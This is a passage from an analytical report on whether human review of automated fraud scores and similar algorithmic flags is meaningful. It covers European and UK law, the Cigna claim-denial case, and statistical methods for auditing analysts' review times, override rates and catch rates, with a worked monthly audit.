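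The judges ruled that producing such a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if another firm "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. They reasoned that people could otherwise be left unprotected, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

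The same reasoning could apply to a supplier of fraud scores if its clients closed accounts almost every time a score was high. It is much less likely to apply inside the online merchant's review band, where analysts who could see the score approved about 81% of orders. However, the ruling concerned credit, and it sets no threshold for how often a client must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. "Almost all cases" describes the facts of that dispute and is not a minimum, so a client that follows 80% of high scores can't tell from the ruling whether it "draws strongly" on them.

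Accuracy might not help the supplier either, because the ruling concerns how heavily the client relies on the score. The theory section describes an unhurried reviewer who did her job well with flags that were 95% accurate. A court that saw only her 2% override rate could reasonably suspect that she had simply followed the flags.

### The British test and the ICO's toolkit

The UK's version of the GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A fraud score for an individual customer is usually profiling, so heavy reliance on one makes meaningful involvement harder to show.

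The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way if they tell the person, let them respond, and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, which benefit claims often contain. A British retailer whose human review is only nominal may therefore have broken fewer rules than a benefit agency in the same position.

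The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the ICO's consultation page still listed no final version in June.

ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists more specific ways to meet the regulator's expectations, including logging overrides with the reasons for each one. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload, enough time, suitable qualifications, and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Organisations that outsource review should check that the contractor does it at the right stage and as directed. Coinbase failed to do this adequately when contractors cleared its backlog.

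An override log could discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the model if they must explain only their disagreements, as Polish job-centre staff had to. The toolkit partly addresses this by also calling for a record of what reviewers considered when making their final decision. A fraud team could also ask for a short reason on a random sample of agreements, so that agreeing is not always quicker.

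The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. This is similar to adding seeded cases to a queue, and it is the only measure in the toolkit that directly tests whether a reviewer would notice a bad recommendation. But the ICO lists it as an option to consider, while it lists override logs and manageable caseloads among the ways to meet its expectations.

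### Fraud detection under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act defines to include overreliance. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

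A reviewer who stays alert to a bias may still give in to it. Many security analysts in Bono's phishing trial accepted a wrong "safe" verdict even though they knew the AI's error rate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that the Act anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a test of whether a human was present and Article 14 of the AI Act as a test of whether oversight works. It points out that someone who monitors a system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who must click "approve" on every case. The contrast fits the wording of the two laws, but the Uber ruling makes it less sharp, because the court classed the decisions as solely automated even though two employees were present.

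Most commercial fraud detection falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. A separate entry covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, or to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A score that only selects claims for a fraud check is harder to classify, but an agency that suspends payments because of the score would find it hard to argue that the entry does not apply.

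| Decision after a fraud flag | GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | AI Act high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer rejects one order | Probably not | No |
| Bank closes an account | Probably | Generally not |
| Platform dismisses a worker | Yes, as in the Uber case | Probably, under a separate entry for managing workers |
| Agency stops a benefit | Yes | Probably |

The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. The GDPR already applies, however, and in 2023 the Amsterdam court decided under it whether human review was real. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* overlooks this when it concludes that only contracts can settle that question until December 2027.

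*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that after the SCHUFA ruling, an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, if a benefit agency's reviewers followed the score in almost every case, a court could still find that the score determined the outcomes, even if the agency had trained the reviewers, warned them about automation bias and given them an override button.

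PPC Land reports that a European Commission proposal from November 2025 would change Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions. An organisation could then automate a decision even where a person could have made it. If the proposal becomes law, fewer cases will depend on whether human review was real.

### Whether the law should set a number

The GDPR, the UK Act, the AI Act and the ICO's toolkit set no minimum review time or override rate. In the toolkit, the ICO tells organisations to document their own target accuracy and acceptable error rates. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance, as PPC Land describes it, requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted, but sets no override rate.

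The main argument for a legal minimum review time is predictability. Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about Uber's review process, so a company that copied it in good faith could not have known whether it was lawful. A minimum would also be quick to check, which matters because European regulators warned in July 2026 that complaint volumes were stretching them. An inspector can compare timestamps much faster than she can reconstruct how an analyst reached a decision. A minimum would also protect analysts by limiting cuts to review time like the one proposed at TD Bank.

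A minimum override rate would be the worse of the two rules. Suppose the system flags 1,000 orders of $200 each, 98% of the flags are correct, and the law requires reviewers to override 5%. A perfect reviewer would clear the 20 honest buyers and then have to approve 30 frauds to reach the quota. At the merchant's costs, the 20 correct overrides would save $3,200 and the 30 forced ones would lose $18,000. The quota would do more damage as the model improved, because more of the required overrides would be frauds.

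A minimum review time would do less harm, but no single minimum would suit every queue. At the online merchant, a 60-second minimum would raise the work on 1,000 alerts from 10.6 hours to at least 16.7, but it would hardly affect a laundering investigation that takes hours. Analysts could also comply by leaving a case open while they did something else. Even if they spent the extra time reviewing the case, it may achieve little, as in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues.

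Companies could also use either number to defend superficial reviews. Uber's two reviewers and written protocols did not persuade the appeal court, because the judges could consider more than the form of the process. If the law had defined meaningful review as at least 60 seconds per case, Uber might have won by showing that its reviews took slightly longer.

A numerical threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for closer inspection than as a pass mark. For each type of case, a regulator could set a time below which nobody could plausibly have opened the records, and require any organisation with faster reviews to show other evidence that they work. A very low override rate could also trigger inspection. An organisation with accurate flags could explain its low rate by showing that its reviewers catch planted errors. This would fit the approach of the Amsterdam court, which required Uber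 to prove that its staff had made a difference.

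## What review time and override rate can show

Case-handling software usually records when an analyst opened a case, when she decided it and whether she agreed with the flag. An inspector can therefore calculate review time and override rate without reading the cases. A very short review time can rule out a real review, because half a second is not long enough to read a card history. But a long review time doesn't prove that the analyst reviewed the case, since she may have been looking at something else.

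### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to internal documents. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared the patient's test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, a doctor signed the denial, usually as part of a batch. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50 at a time.

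At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At one minute each, they would take 5,000.

The number of denials supports the report even without the timing. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to an internal scorecard. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every weekday would have had less than 10 seconds per claim. One minute per claim would have taken about 2,017 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in those two months. This argument depends on the scorecard's count, which Cigna declined to discuss with the reporters.

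Cigna disputes the account. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna (2023) adds that the check takes place after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also rejects the word "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing by both sides in that lawsuit, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

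Most of this defends the matching rule, which could be right nearly every time even if the doctor reviewed claims in name only. A doctor who sees only the codes and the policy is repeating a comparison the software has already made. In one case in the ProPublica report, Cigna refused to cover a patient's $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer who read the medical record found the test justified.

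Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using PxDx. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal district court rejected that reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also let the patients pursue a claim under a California law that allows only licensed professionals to deny treatment as medically unnecessary. The patients allege that doctors spent 1.2 seconds per request, which was too little time even to oversee the algorithm.

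A court at this stage assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so that ruling does not show that the figure is right. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, and dismissed the other claims of three patients because the evidence indicated that PxDx had not handled their cases.

The case is still open. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. Both sides proposed a deadline of 11 January 2027 for Cigna to oppose the request in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The same filing lists the trial date as 30 November 2027.

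### How recorded times mislead

Most fraud teams will have less extreme figures, which are harder to interpret, partly because recorded review time can include time when a flag is open but nobody is looking at it. If an analyst decides 95 flags in 10 seconds each and leaves five others open during a 17-minute break, her average review time is about 60 seconds. Software can stop the clock after a period without a click or a scroll, but it would then also miss some time spent reading.

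An average can also hide that most reviews were much faster. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds could mean that doctors spent about a second on every claim. It could equally mean that they signed 98% of claims in batches, at 0.2 seconds each, and spent 50 seconds on each of the rest, so that only a few patients received a real review. The full distribution of times would distinguish these possibilities.

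Recorded times can also make a real review look fake. An analyst may read ten related orders together, see that they share a delivery address, and then submit all ten decisions in ten seconds. A benefits officer may phone a claimant before opening the case on screen. The number of cases can help check such explanations, as it did for Cigna. Paid hours divided by cases gives the most time a reviewer could have spent per case on average, including work away from the screen.

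The share of reviews below a floor is more useful than the average review time. The floor is the shortest time in which anyone could open and read the necessary records, and a team can find it by timing a few experienced analysts working as fast as they can. Some decisions below the floor will still be legitimate, such as the ten linked orders, so it is worth reading a sample before drawing conclusions.

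### What makes up an override rate

An override rate combines good and bad decisions. Let *e* be the model's error rate, meaning the share of its recommendations that are wrong. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. She overrides a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the correct ones, so her override rate is

*O* = *e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Many combinations of *c* and *f* give the same *O*. The table shows two reviewers who each handle 1,000 flags, of which 10% are wrong.

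| | Careful reviewer (*c* = 41%, *f* = 1%) | Haphazard reviewer (*c* = 5%, *f* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overridden (of 100) | 41 | 5 |
| Correct flags overridden (of 900) | 9 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 68 | 140 |

Without review, 100 decisions would have been wrong. The careful reviewer reduces that number by about a third, and the haphazard one increases it by 40. On a $200 order, a false rejection costs the merchant $160 and a missed fraud costs $600. At those costs, the careful reviewer saves the merchant about $1,200, and the haphazard one loses it about $26,000.

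The override rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate. Since (1 − *e*)·*f* cannot be negative, *e*·*c* cannot be larger than *O*, and therefore

*c* ≤ *O*/*e*

If 10% of flags are wrong and reviewers override 1% of flags, they catch at most 10% of the wrong flags, and they catch that many only if every override is correct.

The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate of *e*. If the true error rate is anywhere from 7% to 13%, the ceiling on the catch rate is between 14% and 8%, so reviewers missed most of the errors either way. But if only 1% of flags are wrong, the ceiling is 100%, and we can't tell from the override rate how many errors got through. The override rate therefore needs to be reported with an error rate. In the theory section, four imaginary reviewers all had override rates of 2%. The ceiling is about 7% for the three whose flags were 73% correct and 40% for the one whose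 flags were 95% correct.

The same reasoning applies to the Polish job centres, where staff changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. If just one profile in ten was wrong, they openly corrected fewer than 40% of the errors.

When reviewers override more often than the model is wrong, the formula gives a minimum for false overrides instead. Even a reviewer who catches every error must then have

*f* ≥ (*O* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

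With 10% of flags wrong and 12% overridden, she has wrongly overridden at least 2.2% of the correct ones.

### Why doctors dismiss so many drug alerts

A high override rate can reflect bad alerts. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors override these warnings very often. Many of the warnings concern risks that the doctor already knows about or that do not matter for the patient.

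Suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 such alerts matter. A doctor who dismisses 98% of the pointless alerts and 18% of the important ones has an override rate of 90%. A doctor who dismisses nine in ten alerts without reading them has the same rate, but misses about 90 important alerts instead of 18. Someone who saw only the override rate might think both doctors were independent or both were careless.

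Drug alerts are only partly comparable to fraud flags, because a doctor has already made a decision when the alert appears and can override it by carrying on. In a fraud queue, it is often easier to agree with the flag. A 90% override rate is therefore less surprising in a hospital than at a retailer, but in both places it is a reason to examine the alerts before blaming the people who read them.

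Money-laundering alerts resemble drug alerts in this respect. Few lead to a report, so an analyst closes most of the alerts she gets, and her low rate of agreement with the system is not evidence that she read the files.

### Reading the two measures together

Combining review time with override rate can show more than either alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for AI agents that need a person's approval before each important action, using the distribution of approval times and how often people edit or reject what the agent proposes. If people approve by reflex, the system would lose its classification as human-approved, whatever its settings require. The paper is a working draft and does not test whether the method works.

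A fraud team could plot review time against override rate, with one point for each analyst in each score range. A point in any of the four corners could have several explanations.

| | Few overrides | Many overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | Accurate flags that are easy to confirm, or agreement without reading | Flags so poor that a glance is enough, or dismissal by habit |
| Long reviews | Careful checks of mostly correct flags, idle screens, or analysts who stay anchored however long they look | Real disagreement over hard cases, or an unsure analyst who clears many frauds |

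Each corner of the chart has at least one innocent and one worrying explanation, so it is mainly useful for deciding where to look further. Short reviews with few overrides are the most urgent to investigate if the flags in that score range are known to be unreliable.

Splitting the points by score can also reveal analysts who rely on their own score cut-off instead of the evidence. An analyst who overrides nearly every flag scored below 550 and none above it is probably doing this, even though her overall override rate and review time might both look normal.

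Differences between analysts' override rates are also informative if the software assigns cases at random. If one analyst overrides 1% of flags and another overrides 12% of similar ones, their error rates must add up to at least 11%, even if nobody knows how many flags are wrong. This is because each analyst's error rate is at least the gap between their override rate and the true share of wrong flags. But small samples can create such differences by chance. A 5% override rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points when measured on 100 flags, and about two on 500.

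Override rates can rise with review time even if extra time doesn't cause more overrides. Suppose analysts spend 20 seconds on easy flags and override 2% of them, and spend 90 seconds on hard flags and override 20%. The hard flags take longer and are more often wrong, which could explain the whole difference. Overriding can also make reviews longer. An analyst who decides to override may then spend a minute writing the justification, and Strickland's participants took longer when they resisted bad advice.

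Randomly assigning workloads would separate the effect of time pressure from the difficulty of the cases. A manager could give each analyst a full queue on some randomly chosen days and a half-sized queue on others, then compare the share of known wrong flags the analyst caught. The comparison would need to use the assigned workload rather than the time the analyst took, or case difficulty would distort the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in catch rate from 40% to 50%, a team would need nearly 400 known wrong flags in each group.

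### Measuring the catch rate

Seeded cases supply those errors. They look like ordinary work but have a known answer. The team takes a past order from a buyer who later proved honest, attaches a flag, and counts how many analysts clear the order. Hsu and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for AI agents, with a safeguard that intercepts each planted action so that it has no effect if a reviewer approves it. A fraud team also needs a safeguard, because a real customer might otherwise lose their account as a result of a test.

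The results are less precise than managers may expect. With 50 seeded wrong flags and a catch rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 14 percentage points

so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Cutting the margin to seven points takes 200 cases. If ten analysts share 50 seeded cases, each gets five, which is far too few to rank them. Monthly results can be added together for a team whose flags and working conditions have not changed much.

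Seeded cases may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the team can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already noticed. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people caught planted errors more often than they caught the model's own errors. Planting too many wrong flags would also keep analysts more alert than usual.

Seeding correct flags as well would show how often analysts clear real frauds. If only incorrect flags were seeded, an analyst who overrode every flag would get a perfect result.

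Blind review takes a random sample of real cases and gives them to a second analyst who sees neither the score nor the first analyst's decision. This can reveal the model's own errors, including kinds nobody has thought to plant. But the second analyst makes mistakes too. Suppose 5% of flags are wrong and she misjudges 20% of cases, which is slightly better than the merchant's analysts did without the score. She will disagree with about 23% of the flags, more than four times the true error rate. Someone has to settle these disagreements with better evidence, for example by calling the buyer. Some of the cases where she agrees with the flag also need checking, because both can be wrong.

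Properly investigating a sample of flags gives both the error rate and the catch rate. If 10% of flags are wrong, a sample of 400 contains about 40 errors, and the team can count how many the original analysts caught. If 2% are wrong, the sample contains about eight errors, which is too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. Seeded cases therefore work better when flags are accurate, and blind samples when they are less accurate.

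Later outcomes cost less to collect, but they cover only cleared orders. Chargebacks on those orders let the team divide its overrides into good and bad, which gives *e*·*c* and (1 − *e*)·*f* separately, though unreported fraud makes the overrides look better than they were. The team still needs *e* from another source to calculate the catch rate, because rejected orders produce no chargebacks.

Appeals usually reveal only a few wrong denials. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a document ProPublica obtained. At that rate, 100 wrong denials would lead to about five appeals. Counting only successful internal appeals would miss even more wrong denials, including the one for the vitamin D test, which only an outside reviewer overturned.

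### When the measure becomes a target

These measures become less reliable once analysts or managers have a reason to influence them. Cigna set expected times for other kinds of review. Its dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group. A former medical director recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, she also alleges that speed influenced raises and bonuses. Cigna says it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

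A company's own targets for slower reviews or more overrides would have the same weaknesses as the legal minimums discussed in the previous section. The haphazard reviewer in the table above has the same catch rate and false override rate as someone who clears one flag in 20 at random, so she would meet a 5% override target every month while making the decisions worse. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not prove good oversight and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but the example above supports its warning.

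Seeded cases are harder to game, but analysts may learn to recognise them by an old date or a reused name and warn each other. A manager who wants a good result can also plant easy cases. These risks are lower if someone outside the team chooses the cases and changes them regularly, and if individual results do not determine anyone's pay.

### Anchored decisions as training labels

An analyst's decision often becomes a label for training the next model, as in the workflow that Shuster and colleagues describe. Using decisions as labels also affects the audit. If the team counts a flag as correct whenever an analyst agreed with it, the model's measured error rate is the override rate.

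Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong and the analysts override ten, all correctly. The true error rate is 10%, so by the ceiling formula they caught at most 10% of the errors. But the error rate calculated from their own labels is 1%. If the manager uses that figure in the formula, the ceiling rises to 100%, and the team appears to have caught every error. When the error rate comes from the analysts' labels, both they and the model will seem more accurate the more often they defer to it.

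The other 90 honest buyers are labeled as fraudsters in the training data, where they make up 9% of the supposed frauds from that queue. These wrong labels then feed into the retraining loop that Pombal and colleagues simulated.

The ICO's audit toolkit treats the risk of reviewers introducing errors into the system's later decisions as a separate one, and calls for controls to prevent it. It suggests testing the review process on a sample of decisions and being able to re-review or overturn the work of a single unreliable reviewer. A fraud team could go further by recording where each label came from, such as a chargeback, a call to the buyer, a blind review, or an analyst who had seen the score. It could then test new models only on labels that did not depend on the score. Seeded cases should stay out of the training data.

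### A worked monthly audit

The following example uses invented figures for a retailer whose five analysts reviewed 40,000 flagged orders of $200 each in one month. A flag is a recommendation to reject the order.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average review time | 55 seconds |
| Median review time | 19 seconds |
| Reviews under the six-second floor | 12,000 (30%) |
| Overrides | 1,200 (3%) |
| Random sample of 400 flags, fully investigated | 40 were wrong, and analysts had cleared 9 of those |
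| Seeded wrong flags | Analysts cleared 11 of 50 |
| Chargebacks on the 1,200 cleared orders after four months | 290 |

The auditor first calculates how much time the analysts had. Five analysts working seven productive hours a day for 20 days have 700 hours, or 63 seconds per flag, so the 55-second average is possible. But the median is much lower, and 30% of decisions took less time than anyone needs to open the records. She reads 100 of these fast decisions, finds five that belonged to groups of linked orders, and concludes that most of the rest were nominal reviews.

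To measure the error rate, senior analysts investigated the random sample without seeing the score or the original decision, and called the buyers where necessary. They found that 10% of the flags were wrong, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. This part of the audit took the most time, at ten minutes per case and 67 hours in total.

With 3% of flags overridden and 10% wrong, the analysts caught at most 30% of the errors. Even if only 7% of flags were wrong, they caught at most about 43% and so missed more than half. They caught 22% of the errors in the seeded cases, with a likely range of 13% to 35%, and almost the same share in the random sample, 9 out of 40.

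She can then solve the formula for the false override rate:

*f* = (*O* − *e*·*c*) ÷ (1 − *e*) = (3% − 10% × 22%) ÷ 90% ≈ 0.9%

Across the whole queue, this means reviewers correctly cleared about 880 honest buyers, wrongly rejected about 3,120 and let through about 320 frauds. The 290 chargebacks fit this estimate, since cardholders do not report every fraud.

A false override rate of 0.9% is low, but it applies to 36,000 correct flags. The 290 known frauds cost $174,000, and clearing the other 910 orders saved at most $145,600. The retailer would have lost less that month by rejecting every flagged order, even before counting the analysts' pay. Among the orders they cleared, 24% were fraudulent, above the break-even point of about 21%. Telling the analysts to override more often would therefore probably increase losses unless they also became better at distinguishing honest buyers from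 thieves.

The auditor checks the seeded cases against review time. Analysts caught none of the 15 they decided in under six seconds and 11 of the 35 they spent longer on. Speed may not have caused the misses, because the analysts chose which flags to hurry through, and those may have been the most convincing ones. For the next test, she halves the queue on randomly chosen days and plants 70 wrong flags under each workload, which gives her about an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the catch rate doubles. She also plants correct flags to see whether the extra time leads analysts to clear more real frauds.
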